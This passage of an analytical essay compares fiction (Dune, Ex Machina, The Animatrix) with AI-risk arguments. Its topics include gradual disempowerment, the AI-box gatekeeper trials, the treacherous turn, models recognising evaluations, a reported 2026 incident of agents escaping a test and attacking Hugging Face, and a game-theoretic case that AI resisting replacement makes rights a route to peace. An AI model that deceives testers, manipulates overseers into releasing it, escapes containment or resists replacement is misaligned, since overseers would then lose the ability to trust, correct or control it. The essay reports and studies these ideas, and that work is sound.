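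The most modern part of the treatise explains why people go along with this. Animals improve by competing with one another, but machines can't compete by themselves, so people do it for them. A person who fails to adopt the better machine is "left behind in the race of competition". A mill owner who keeps the old loom goes out of business, so the new loom spreads even if nobody wants machines to rule.

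The Erewhonians decide to destroy every invention from the previous 271 years. They settle on that figure after years of wrangling over whether to spare a type of mangle that washerwomen used to press laundry, which turns out to be just recent enough to be destroyed. Civil wars follow and nearly ruin the country. Butler was joking, but anyone who writes a ban on a technology has to decide which borderline cases it covers.

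### Dependence without a revolt

In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms and talk to one another through screens. The Machine supplies food, air, music and medicine, and they come to worship its instruction manual. It has no apparent wishes. Each engineer understands only a small part of it, so when its repair system begins to fail, no one can fix it. People complain about the spoiled music and then the bad air, but they get used to each, until eventually the Machine stops and they die.

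Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is about machines whose directive to protect people goes much too far. They arrive as a product, and the main character, who sells household robots, loses his business to them because they do everything better. The machines take over driving, cooking and any work with a risk of injury. He ends the story sitting with his hands folded because they have left him nothing else to do.

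Forster's people can no longer look after themselves, while Williamson's still can but aren't allowed to. In both stories, people lose control to machines through a series of conveniences. Neither story requires a second group of men who use the machines to rule, as Herbert's does.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

More than a century after Forster, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) made a systematic argument that people could lose control of society in this way. Gradual disempowerment means that humans lose control little by little as they hand work and decisions to AI, without any revolt. The argument has six steps.

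1. Economies, governments and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.

2. People keep these systems on their side in two ways. They act deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because the systems need their work. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all want to earn money, and the customer has money because somebody needs the customer's work too. Wages make up about 60 per cent of the American economy, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent.

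3. If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike has little force when the employer has a replacement ready. A government that taxes AI companies instead of workers has less reason to please its citizens, as happens in some states that live on oil revenue.

4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, such as media that exploit psychological weaknesses. AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

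5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on changing public opinion. The obvious remedy, in which the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them.

6. People end up unable to command resources or influence what happens. They might remain comfortable while losing their say, or they might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food because AI systems can put them to more profitable use.

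This can happen without any AI plotting against anyone. Each company or government only has to find that delegating a little more to AI works better, and those that refuse lose out to those that delegate. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge earlier versions of the idea, including Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's 2023 account of fully automated companies that trade mainly with each other.

Herbert's line resembles the start of this argument, since in both cases people give up their thinking for some benefit and lose their freedom. Herbert's worry is that power ends up with a few humans. Kulveit and colleagues note that economists usually have the same worry about AI, but they ask readers to consider that power might pass from humans generally to AI systems. Forster is closer to them on this point, and Butler is closer on the cause, because he explained why people would lose so much by refusing.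 Herbert doesn't explain why people didn't take their thinking back as soon as they saw what was happening.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in these gradual scenarios slide towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. But English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects societies to split between people whose living depends on AI and people it has pushed aside, and he thinks the anticipation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the technology arrives. Herbert's Jihad is an upheaval of this kind, driven by human anger.

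Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it early. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might obey it. Jedlička's examples show that people are likely to resist, though he admits that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Herbert never explains how his rebels defeat rulers who have thinking machines.

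### The ban and its price

Herbert thought harder about life after the ban. DiTommaso (1992), in *History and Historical Effect in Frank Herbert's Dune*, treats the Jihad as the root of the novel's feudal empire. Technology largely stops developing, and an index lists the acceptable machines. People still need calculation, so they train human specialists to do it. Mentats serve noble houses as living computers, and the Spacing Guild keeps higher mathematics to itself and has a monopoly on travel between planets. Training depends on rank, and a rigid class system keeps, in Herbert's phrase, "a place for every man and every man in his place". A poor labourer on the planet Arrakis will probably never earn enough to leave it.

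The crusaders got rid of the machines but not of the men who ruled other men. This is the most original part of Herbert's treatment, because it follows from his premise. If scarce thinking power lets its owners dominate everyone else, moving that power from computers into a few highly trained people won't end the domination. Herbert also saw gains from the revolt, which one character says "took away a crutch" and forced human minds to develop.

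The real proposals of 2025 and 2026 are much narrower than the ban in *Dune*. Herbert's crusaders destroyed machines that people already relied on, and they meant the ban to be permanent. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it.

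In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", AI researchers asked the American government for technical and legal controls to relieve the "intense competitive pressure" on AI companies, as quoted by The Free Press Journal. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, followed in September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Both documents address the pace of AI development, and neither proposes a ban on thinking machines.

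Herbert passes over much of what makes these proposals difficult, including verification. A company that slows down needs to know that its competitors have slowed down too, which is one reason to want outside evaluators. Elon Musk suggested that rival companies test each other's products, and The Free Press Journal objected that they don't trust one another enough. In *Dune*, people enforce a religious taboo on themselves and their neighbours, and no inspectors look for hidden computers. *Dune notes* finds it puzzling that even the most cynical groups in the novels still obey the taboo thousands of years later, when a thinking machine would serve them so well. A taboo that strong would solve the problem, but governments cannot negotiate one, and in the novel it took generations of war to create.

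Herbert gives only slightly more attention to defection from the ban. In his 1965 glossary, he mentions that two planets, Ix and Richese, escaped the worst effects of the Jihad, and he refers readers to a fictional history book for the details. In later novels, the Ixians do build devices that imitate the mind. Real governments would have to take defection more seriously. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI, the countries whose people have the least power may end up with the strongest economies. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps and to depend on international coordination. Herbert's empire avoids the worst of this problem because one emperor and one shipping monopoly have power over all the rival houses.

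Herbert's commandment is also vague about what it forbids. A pocket calculator does something that only human minds used to do, but few people would call it the likeness of a human mind. Herbert mentions no disputes over where the line falls, though there must have been many. Butler's dispute over the mangle is a better guide to the problem of drafting a law on "superintelligence". The drafters would have to choose a measurable limit, and somebody's useful product would fall just outside it.

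### "Butlerian Jihad" as a political label

"Butlerian Jihad" has become shorthand for radical opposition to AI, though people who use the phrase disagree about whether they want one. In May 2026, OffGuardian's *Butlerian Jihad When?*, a video post on a fringe website, announced that an uprising had begun and asked whether it would be a Butlerian Jihad or a neo-Luddite movement. *Dune's Butlerian Jihad and Our Own*, a teacher's newsletter, applies the name to something much milder, the growing reluctance of ordinary people to use AI.

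In The Blaze's *Against the Butlerian Jihad!*, a conservative writer rejects the idea, which his readers had assumed he supported, and associates it with calls for airstrikes on data centres. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal of that sort in 2023, but it was less like a jihad than the label suggests, because he wanted governments to enforce an international agreement against data centres that violated it.

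The academic article *A Butlerian Hauntology* traces the Butlerian Jihad to *Erewhon*, criticises Herbert for treating "jihad" and "crusade" as the same thing, and considers what Luddism might offer as a political project. Plough's *Maniacal Visions* also links the name to *Erewhon*, and describes the enemy as machines that "endeavored to replace humanity". This is a fair paraphrase of what the rebels feared, since Herbert wrote that their new principle was "Man may not be replaced", but it leaves out the men who owned the machines.

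### Dune and the five checks

*Dune* appeared long before serious proposals to ban advanced AI, but it was not the first work to raise these ideas. Fifteen years earlier, Norbert Wiener described Herbert's central danger in a nonfiction book, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He wrote that machines helpless by themselves might allow one group of people to increase its control over everyone else. Forster had written about dependence on machines 56 years before *Dune*, and Butler had imagined a ban on machines 93 years before it.

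Herbert does better at explaining the mechanism, because he gives a plausible cause in two steps. But his explanation is incomplete without Butler's point about competition, which explains why sensible people would take the first step and find it hard to reverse.

The line about "other men with machines" fits AI reasonably well so far, since Jedlička reports that a handful of corporations control leading AI research. It would not fit if anyone could cheaply build the most capable AI, because then nobody would have much opportunity to rule others by owning it. But the line is less impressive as a remark about AI in particular, because it would also have fit factories in 1850 or broadcasting in 1930.

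Herbert's debt to Butler makes his ideas less independent. But Kulveit and colleagues build their case mainly on economics, political science and earlier AI research, so their agreement with Herbert is better evidence that he had noticed something real than agreement from a writer who started from *Dune* would be.

Herbert was most wrong about human ability. A mentat in *Dune* tells his employer, the Baron Harkonnen, that the Baron himself could outperform the old computers. Something like this has to be true in the novel, because its empire can do without thinking machines only if training can turn people into adequate substitutes. Nobody has found a way to train a mentat, so supporters of a real ban would have to give up whatever the machines could have done.

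## Did Ex Machina anticipate the worry about AI that deceives its testers, or borrow it?

In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina*, Nathan, the founder of a search-engine company, invites a young programmer called Caleb to spend a week at a remote house testing Ava, a robot with a woman's face who lives behind glass. Caleb has to decide whether she is conscious. He objects that this isn't a Turing test, because in a Turing test the judge cannot see whether he is talking to a person or a machine. Nathan answers that Ava would easily pass a Turing test, and that he wants to find out whether Caleb will feel that she is conscious while knowing that she is a robot.

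Ava can cause power cuts that disable Nathan's cameras. During one she warns Caleb not to trust Nathan, and during another she says she wants to be with Caleb. When Caleb learns that Nathan intends to replace her with a newer model and wipe her memory, he plans her escape. Nathan then tells him that the real test was whether Ava could use him to get out. He calls her "a rat in a maze" whose one way out was Caleb, according to the transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)*. Nathan had used Caleb's internet searches to pick him as a decent young man with no family and no girlfriend. Nathan has overheard the escape plan through a hidden camera and thinks he has stopped it, but Caleb changed the door locks the day before. Ava gets out, kills Nathan with the help of Kyoko, another of his robots, and leaves Caleb locked inside.

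Nathan explains the problem of testing Ava most clearly when he asks about her affection for Caleb. Caleb has wondered whether a machine can like someone or can only simulate liking them. Nathan suggests that Ava may be able to like people but be pretending to like Caleb because he is useful. A test that could tell whether a machine had feelings would still not show whether it was lying.

### Which came first

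Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that people could not confine a much faster mind forever. Nine years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, tried to demonstrate something similar with volunteers. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) lists two trials, one with Nathan Russell and one with David McFadzean. Yudkowsky played an AI in a sealed computer, and each volunteer played the gatekeeper who could release it. They communicated only by text, for at least two hours. Yudkowsky would owe Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if he failed to persuade them to release the AI. Both released it, and he has refused to explain how he persuaded them.

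The rules Yudkowsky wrote up afterwards banned real bribes and verbal tricks. A release counted only if the gatekeeper freed the AI knowingly and voluntarily. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none, but had to keep talking. Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret because anyone who read the winning argument would say it wouldn't have worked on them.

Michael Wiik, a member of the mailing list where Yudkowsky announced the trials, called the idea ridiculous. He wrote that the person playing the AI could lie, and that the first lie could be agreeing to the rules. Yudkowsky replied that the gatekeeper had the final say on whether anyone had broken the rules, and had to be the one to announce the release. This deals with cheating, but two volunteers with a few dollars at stake are very little evidence, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal". A later player describes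 the same outcome in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. The trials do suggest that some people who are sure they would refuse to release the AI are wrong, at least when refusing protects nothing real.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the worry to testing in *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014. Developers might keep an AI in a closed environment, watch how it behaves and release it if it behaves well. An AI with goals they would dislike has a strong reason to behave well until its release, if it is clever enough to work out their rule. The developers should therefore expect good behaviour from both safe and dangerous AIs. Bostrom called the change in behaviour that follows release a "treacherous turn".

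*Ex Machina* premiered that December and reached British cinemas in January 2015, so it was the last to be released. But Garland had shot it before Bostrom's book appeared, in the summer of 2013, according to StudioDaily's *All About the Six-Week F65/F55 Shoot* (2015). Engadget's *'Ex Machina' director embraces the rise of superintelligent AI* (2015) reports that he had the idea during pre-production on an earlier film, *Dredd*, while reading a book about consciousness by Murray Shanahan, a roboticist at Imperial College London. Shanahan's *Embodiment and the Inner Life* came out in 2010, and pre-production on *Dredd* began that August, according to *Judge Dredd to be Shot in 3D in Cape Town, South Africa*. Shanahan told Holmes in *Ex Machina Hidden Easter Egg and Interview with Murray Shanahan* that he first heard from Garland in 2013. He recalled in Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific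 Advisor* (2017) that the script was "95% done" by then.

This conflicts with Garland's remark in Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots* that he had been working on the film "for about 15 years". He may have meant his whole career in cinema. Even if he meant it literally, he would have started around 2000, several years after Vinge's essay.

Garland therefore dramatised a debate that already existed, though he may not have taken the story from the people who were having it. He has said it began with a friend interested in neuroscience, who agreed with the physicist Roger Penrose that machines could never be sentient. Garland instinctively disagreed and started reading so that he could argue back. In Shanahan's book he found a case for explaining consciousness in physical terms. Shanahan told Smith, in *Imperial researcher talks about his involvement in the film Ex-Machina*, that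 he influenced the film mainly through the book and later made only "a few tiny changes" to the script. Shanahan also wrote the code that Caleb types on screen, which prints the book's catalogue number when run.

Garland discusses consciousness at length in his interviews with Engadget and Scientific American but never mentions Yudkowsky or the gatekeeper trials. He may still have heard of them, because he also said he read everything he could about AI. Either way, there is an indirect connection through *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which StudioDaily lists among his inspirations and on which I. J. Good advised.

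### What Garland added

Yudkowsky's gatekeepers knew their job was to keep the AI in, and the rules gave them the authority to let it out. Caleb thinks he is an examiner and has no right to release Ava. He can do it only because he is in the house and can steal a keycard. Yudkowsky deliberately excluded this case from his trials, though he noted that a real AI might escape by persuading "a night janitor with a cellphone". He also suggested that others try a variant in which the gatekeeper could physically free the AI but had no right to. Garland's plot is close to that variant. A laboratory that worried only about the people who authorise a release would overlook someone like Caleb.

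The film also makes the tester's feelings the weak point in the test. Garland wrote the exchange about the Turing test in response to one of the people who checked his script, who told him that such a test needs blind controls. Shanahan admired the result and named it the "Garland test", in which people see that something is a robot and the question is whether they still feel that it is conscious. He connects it to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that people treat their neighbours as fellow creatures without first concluding from evidence that they are conscious. After a few days, Caleb treats Ava the same way.

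This is a convincing description of how people behave, but a very insecure test. The result depends on Caleb's reaction, so a machine can improve its result by manipulating him. The feeling that convinces him Ava is conscious also makes him want to rescue her. She is much better at influencing him than he is at resisting. In one session she reverses their roles and questions him, and she catches him lying about his favourite colour and his earliest memory. He has no similar way to check whether she is lying. When Caleb asks Nathan whether he designed Ava's face from Caleb's pornography searches, Nathan doesn't deny it.

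People's attachment to machines was already an old subject when Ex Machina came out. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was troubled by how readily its users confided in it. Unlike ELIZA, which had no goal that their trust could serve, Ava needs Caleb's trust to escape.

Nathan wanted someone "with a moral compass", and that quality makes Caleb most vulnerable to Ava. She appeals to it by asking what will happen to her if she fails, and whether anyone tests Caleb and might switch him off. When he says no, she asks, "Then why do I?" The question is fair, and a tester who didn't care about the answer would have been much harder to recruit. A company could protect itself against manipulation by choosing testers who don't care whether an AI suffers, but they would be poorly suited to noticing if it did. Garland connects the debates about control and rights most effectively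 here, because an honest plea for help and an attack on security would sound the same to Caleb.

Nathan adds to the danger by working alone, without colleagues who might have warned him against designing a test that Ava passes by escaping. He chooses the tester, has him sign a confidentiality agreement and misleads him about what the test measures. Garland told Scientific American that he made Nathan a technology founder because "where else would this guy come from?" Garland had finished filming before Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014. He told Engadget that if an AI with too much power caused serious trouble, that would be an argument for "checks and balances", not against AI.

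The outside evaluators that Dario Amodei proposed would be one such check, but only if they were more independent than Caleb. They would need to know what they were testing and be free to tell someone else what they found. Even then, detecting deception may not be enough. Nathan knows that Ava is manipulating Caleb, since he set her up to do it, and he has their plan on tape, but he still loses because he misjudges Caleb.

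### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky's claim was about a superhuman mind, and in 2002 he could test it only by playing the part himself. Researchers can now measure how persuasive AI systems are. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. The AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

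These results make Caleb's behaviour more believable, and they did not depend on a robot with a beautiful face. They still differ from the gatekeeper trials, because people who give to charity after a conversation have usually not decided beforehand to refuse whatever they are told, and giving breaks no rule. A threefold advantage over canvassers does not show that an AI could talk a trained security officer into opening a door.

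In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues studied whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. They gave models transcripts of AI systems at work, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

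An example shows why this matters for Bostrom's argument. Suppose a laboratory thinks a new model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that safe models pass its test 95 per cent of the time. If unsafe models don't recognise the test and pass only 20 per cent of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is safe from 50 to 83 per cent. If unsafe models recognise the test, act as if they were safe and pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass raises that chance to just 51 per cent, so the laboratory learns almost nothing. But a model might recognise a test without deceiving the tester, by behaving exactly as it would anywhere else. Ava doesn't need to work out that she is being tested, because everyone tells her so and hides only the test's purpose.

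The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face, resembles the end of the film, but the agents' motive seems to have differed from Ava's. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, which would mean they were still concerned with the test even when they were outside it. Ava, by contrast, wants to leave. She tells Caleb that she would like to stand at a busy road junction and watch people, and she goes to one after her escape, when nobody is assessing her any longer.

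Nathan's test counts escape as a pass. So a machine that had no interest in the outside world, but had worked out how Nathan was scoring it and wanted only a good score, would also have charmed Caleb and opened the doors. Garland doesn't explore this possibility, but it is closer to what METR described than Ava's wish for freedom is.

### Ava as a prisoner

Garland sees Ava as a prisoner rather than a warning about deceptive machines. In Popular Science's *Writer/Director Alex Garland Discusses His Latest AI-Inspired Film ‘Ex Machina’*, he said he felt closest to her, not to the two men. He described her as "a sentient creature who is imprisoned" and said her actions seem much more reasonable if one sees "a woman in a glass box". Much in the film supports this view. Caleb finds recordings of earlier female robots whom Nathan also held captive, one of whom asks again and again why he won't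 let her out. Kyoko serves Nathan in silence. On this reading, Ava lies to her testers for the same reason a kidnapped woman might lie to her kidnapper, and calling her deception a failure of AI safety takes Nathan's side.

*Ex Machina* is also a story about men who design and judge women. Nick Jones, reviewing the film in the journal *Science Fiction Film and Television*, accepted that it equates women with machines but argued that it does so to criticise the masculine culture that Nathan and Caleb represent. He pointed out that Turing's original test made a similar equation. Turing began with a party game in which a man pretends to be a woman, then replaced the man with a machine. In *Alex Garland*, an interview in Lightspeed, Garland said that he had asked people to check the script's gender politics as well as its science, and that some critics still accused him of the opposite of what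 he believes. The critics had some reason to be suspicious, since the camera often shows Ava to the audience as Nathan arranged for Caleb to see her.

Reading the film as a story about captivity leads to different advice. When Scientific American suggested that the film shows we won't be able to control AIs, Garland said he meant that people shouldn't try to control sentient ones, "because they would come with rights". He was uneasy about an open letter in which AI scientists who had met in Puerto Rico in January 2015 promised to ensure that AIs do what we want. He could accept that goal only if the AIs were not self-aware. Anyone who cites *Ex Machina* as an argument for stronger containment is therefore contradicting its director, though the flaw in Nathan's test is real whatever Garland meant by it.

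Caleb's fate is the main difficulty for this reading. He has risked a great deal to free Ava, and she leaves him locked in a house with no obvious way out. Garland says she sees both men as her captors and feels empathy for other machines. She may also fear that Caleb would tell people what she is. But she politely asks him to stay where he is, repairs herself with parts from the other robots and ignores his shouts. Her treatment of Caleb fits the indifference that worries Eden better than her treatment of Nathan does, since she asks Nathan what it is like to have made something that hates him.

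### Is Ava a person?

Nathan says that Ava used self-awareness, imagination and empathy to escape, and that if that isn't true AI, nothing is. She has shown that she can make long plans and understand what Caleb believes and wants. Many philosophers would count those abilities towards being a person, along with her questions about who has the right to switch her off, but none of this establishes that she feels anything. Omohundro's chess-playing robot, which has no feelings in his argument, would also manipulate someone who was keeping it from its next game.

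Garland gives the audience little more evidence than Caleb has. Films usually signal to viewers when a character is lying, but he told the actors not to. He also cut the strongest hint that Ava's mind might be quite unlike ours. In the published script, the audience sees her last conversation, with a helicopter pilot, from her point of view, as a stream of waveforms and facial-recognition data that the directions call "utterly alien". Shanahan told Y Combinator that this ending would have made people ask how alien she is, though she might still have been conscious and able to suffer.

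Shanahan also wanted Garland to cut a moment near the end when Ava smiles alone on the stairs, because he thought it too human. As Shanahan remembers it, Garland wanted to keep the smile because nobody would smile in private unless they were conscious in the way we are. That inference is reasonable for people but weaker for a machine built to reproduce human expressions, since it might produce them whether or not anyone was looking.

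If Ava is a person, Nathan has imprisoned her and intends to destroy her mind, and killing him may be self-defence. She could still be dangerous. Garland himself drew the comparison with humans when he said that a human intelligence can be fantastically dangerous if it has the powers of Stalin. People who are owed their freedom can still do terrible things with it, and leaving Caleb trapped would be a serious wrong if a human had done it. Caleb treats Ava's claim to rights as a reason to trust her, but whether she deserves rights and whether he should have trusted her are separate questions.

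### Applying the five checks

*Ex Machina* came too late to have anticipated the worry about AI that deceives its testers. Vinge and Yudkowsky had both argued that an AI could get past its keepers, and Yudkowsky had identified persuasion as the means more than a decade before the film. Bostrom's account of an AI that behaves well in order to be released also reached the public first, though only by a few months and too late to have influenced the script. Garland has a better claim to have anticipated a narrower worry, that a tester's concern for an AI's welfare could lead the tester to release it. The rules of Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment allowed appeals to pity, along with every other kind of argument, but didn't single them out.

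The film is unusually good at explaining how an AI might come to deceive its tester. Ava has a reason to leave, the test rewards her for affecting Caleb, and Caleb can reach the locks. A designer of AI tests could remove any of those conditions. The story is also specific enough to be wrong, and it was largely wrong as a guide to the July incident, since METR's explanation doesn't depend on anyone falling for an AI.

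It is harder to judge whether Garland came up with the escape plot independently. He openly took his approach to consciousness from Shanahan, but there is no sign in his interviews that he took the escape from Yudkowsky or Bostrom. If he did arrive at it separately, by asking what a prisoner in Ava's position would do, his agreement with them is modest evidence that the problem is real.

Garland's largest misses are that Ava has a body and that there is only one of her. She has to walk out of the house and take a helicopter to escape, so Nathan could have stopped her with a more secure door. The systems people test in 2026 are software, and hundreds of copies can run at once. Garland knew he was simplifying. He told Engadget that superintelligent machines probably wouldn't be like humans, and that a film like his might add to the confusion.

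## Did The Animatrix anticipate the argument that denying AI rights leads to war?

In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that gave robots their name, Helena Glory visits an island factory that makes artificial workers and ships them around the world. She represents the League of Humanity, a group of people campaigning to free them. The managers have heard such appeals before and find them funny. When she says robots ought to earn wages, they ask what a robot would buy, since nothing pleases it and it will eat anything.

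The managers have a point, since Čapek's robots want nothing that wages could buy. They have bodies of living tissue, but their makers left out whatever didn't help them work, including the ability to enjoy things. The trouble starts after Dr Gall, one of the factory's scientists, alters a few hundred robots at Helena's request to make them more like people. She hopes this will keep them from hating people, but they come to resent their masters and lead the other robots in a revolt.

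Robots can't reproduce, so the besieged managers plan to trade the secret of making them for their own lives, but they learn that Helena has burned it. One manager goes out to buy the robots off with the company's money and dies on the electric fence. The robots spare a single builder, because he works with his hands as they do. Čapek's play contains the exploited workers, the campaign for their rights and the war, but not the argument that rights would have prevented the war. Helena's attempt to help the robots even helps cause the war.

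### From a murder trial to a world war

"The Second Renaissance" (2003) has nearly the opposite moral, because people bring the war on themselves by refusing what the machines ask for. It is a two-part short in *The Animatrix*, a collection that fills in the background to *The Matrix* (1999), in which machines keep humanity in a simulated world. Mahiro Maeda directed the short from a story by the Wachowskis, who made *The Matrix*.

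Maeda presents the story as a documentary from an archive. By the mid-twenty-first century, people live in leisure while intelligent robots do the menial work. According to Matrix Wiki's *The Second Renaissance*, a robot called B1-66ER overhears its owner planning to scrap it, and kills the owner and the owner's dogs. At its trial, a lawyer reads from *Dred Scott v. Sandford*, the 1857 judgment in which the US Supreme Court held that Black Americans could not be citizens. The court finds B1-66ER guilty, and the authorities order the destruction of every robot of its kind. Robots and human sympathisers protest, and people destroy large numbers of robots.

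The survivors establish their own state, Zero One. It takes over most of the world's manufacturing while human economies collapse, and the human powers respond with a blockade. Zero One then sends ambassadors to the United Nations with a plan for stable relations and an application to join. The United Nations refuses, and human forces attack Zero One with nuclear weapons. The machines survive the bombing and advance. Humans black out the sky to cut off the machines' solar power, but the machines still win and then draw energy from human bodies.

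Viewers may be hearing only the machines' account of the war. The fan site Matrix Resolutions argues that machines must have written the archive, because the narrator calls the robots "loyal and pure" and describes humans as if they were an odd species of animal. The title also calls humanity's defeat a renaissance. If the site is right, it is the machines who claim that people caused the war by denying rights, and a human historian might have spent more time on the murder.

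### Why two sides might both choose to attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein make a similar argument. To keep humans safe, they want the law to let highly capable AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They set aside whether such systems are conscious or have moral status.

The argument concerns an AI that is at least partly misaligned, can plan strategically and has enough power that people can't be sure of controlling it, but not enough to be sure of defeating them. The law today treats any AI as its owner's property. Suppose the goals of a company's AI overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, and a replacement would raise this to 80 per cent. The company has good reason to switch, and the AI has good reason to resist, as Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals predicts.

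The police and the government would join the dispute on the owner's side. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI that killed only the chief executive trying to shut it down would face reprisals from many more people. B1-66ER does almost exactly this, and the reprisals extend to every robot like it. A more calculating machine would foresee the reprisals and plan from the start to disable everyone who might come to the owner's aid. People who understood this would want to strike before the machine was ready.

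Salib and Goldstein model the choice as a game between people and AI. Each can either attack, which means trying to permanently disable the other, or leave the other alone. In this table, the AI's payoff comes first.

| Before AI has rights | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

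If the AI expects people to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If it expects them to leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to people. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise not to attack doesn't help, because whoever believes it becomes an easier target.

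Salib and Goldstein argue that the threat of punishment won't deter an AI that already expects people to destroy it, because it has nothing more to lose. B1-66ER is in this position when it kills its owner. The owner had already decided to have it destroyed, so a court that sentences it to destruction is threatening it with nothing worse.

Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains a great deal, that striking first is better than defending, and that war on both sides destroys more than a one-sided attack. If the payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent were only 2,500, neither side would want to do it, and peace would be possible without any new rights. They acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. Their model shows how treating AI as property could lead to war, but not how likely that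 war is.

### How contracts change the choice

Salib and Goldstein think that a right not to be scrapped, the obvious remedy for B1-66ER's problem, would not reliably keep the peace. In their example, the law forbids companies to delete an AI but still lets them use it as they like. An AI that obeys while people exploit it then gets a payoff of 1,500 instead of nothing, and people get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI does better by obeying than by fighting, which would bring it 1,000, and people still do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone, so the result is an uneasy peace.

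This peace fails if the numbers change slightly. If attacking an opponent who held back were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to keep it obedient. That would leave them with less than 2,999, when they could get 3,000 by leaving it alone. The AI would also have good reason to doubt that the protection would last, since people would lose whatever it gained.

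Trade can benefit both sides. Salib and Goldstein have ordinary deals in mind, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time that it can use as it wishes. They don't propose a single treaty against war, because if one side broke it there might be no court left to hear the case. Without an enforceable contract, a party that takes the goods and gives nothing in return gets a payoff of 5, and the other party gets nothing. If the victim can sue, cheating yields only 2, less than the 3 that each party gets from an honest exchange.

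Each side earns only 3 from an exchange, far less than the 5,000 an attacker might seize, but the two sides can keep trading after a conquest would have ended. After 1,667 exchanges, each has earned 5,001. The payoffs are then as follows, again with the AI's first.

| After AI has the right to contract, own and sue | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
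| AI trades | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

If each side expects the other to trade, neither gains by attacking. But if one side expects an attack, its best reply is to attack too, since a payoff of 1,000 is better than nothing. Rights therefore make peace possible but don't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and it is one reason they want to grant rights early, while AI is still too weak to be a threat. People would show their intentions more convincingly by granting rights before they have to.

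The right to make contracts depends on the other two rights. If an AI couldn't own anything, its owner could take whatever it earned. If people could destroy it at will, their offers would be hard to tell from threats.

The arithmetic is less robust than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. That is true only when the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth 1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 300 in total and never reaches 5,000. Trade comes out ahead only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per exchange. A rate that low might be realistic for millions of quick deals, but not for a few large ones, or if either side thinks the arrangement could soon collapse.

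People must also have something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein use the economic idea of comparative advantage to explain how they could. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she saves money by paying an accountant $300, because that half hour is worth $500 to her. Similarly, an AI that is better than people at everything might still hire them to look after its servers if doing the job itself would use up scarce computer chips. But if the AI is short of energy, people compete with it for what it needs most. Salib and Goldstein say it would then do better to take the power supply and let people "starve in the dark".

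They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. In all of these cases the traders were human, and neither side could copy itself or expect to become far more capable than the other.

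### Would trade have saved Zero One?

Zero One is hard to reconcile with the belief that trade brings peace. It already sells goods to the world before the war, and the war starts because it sells so many.

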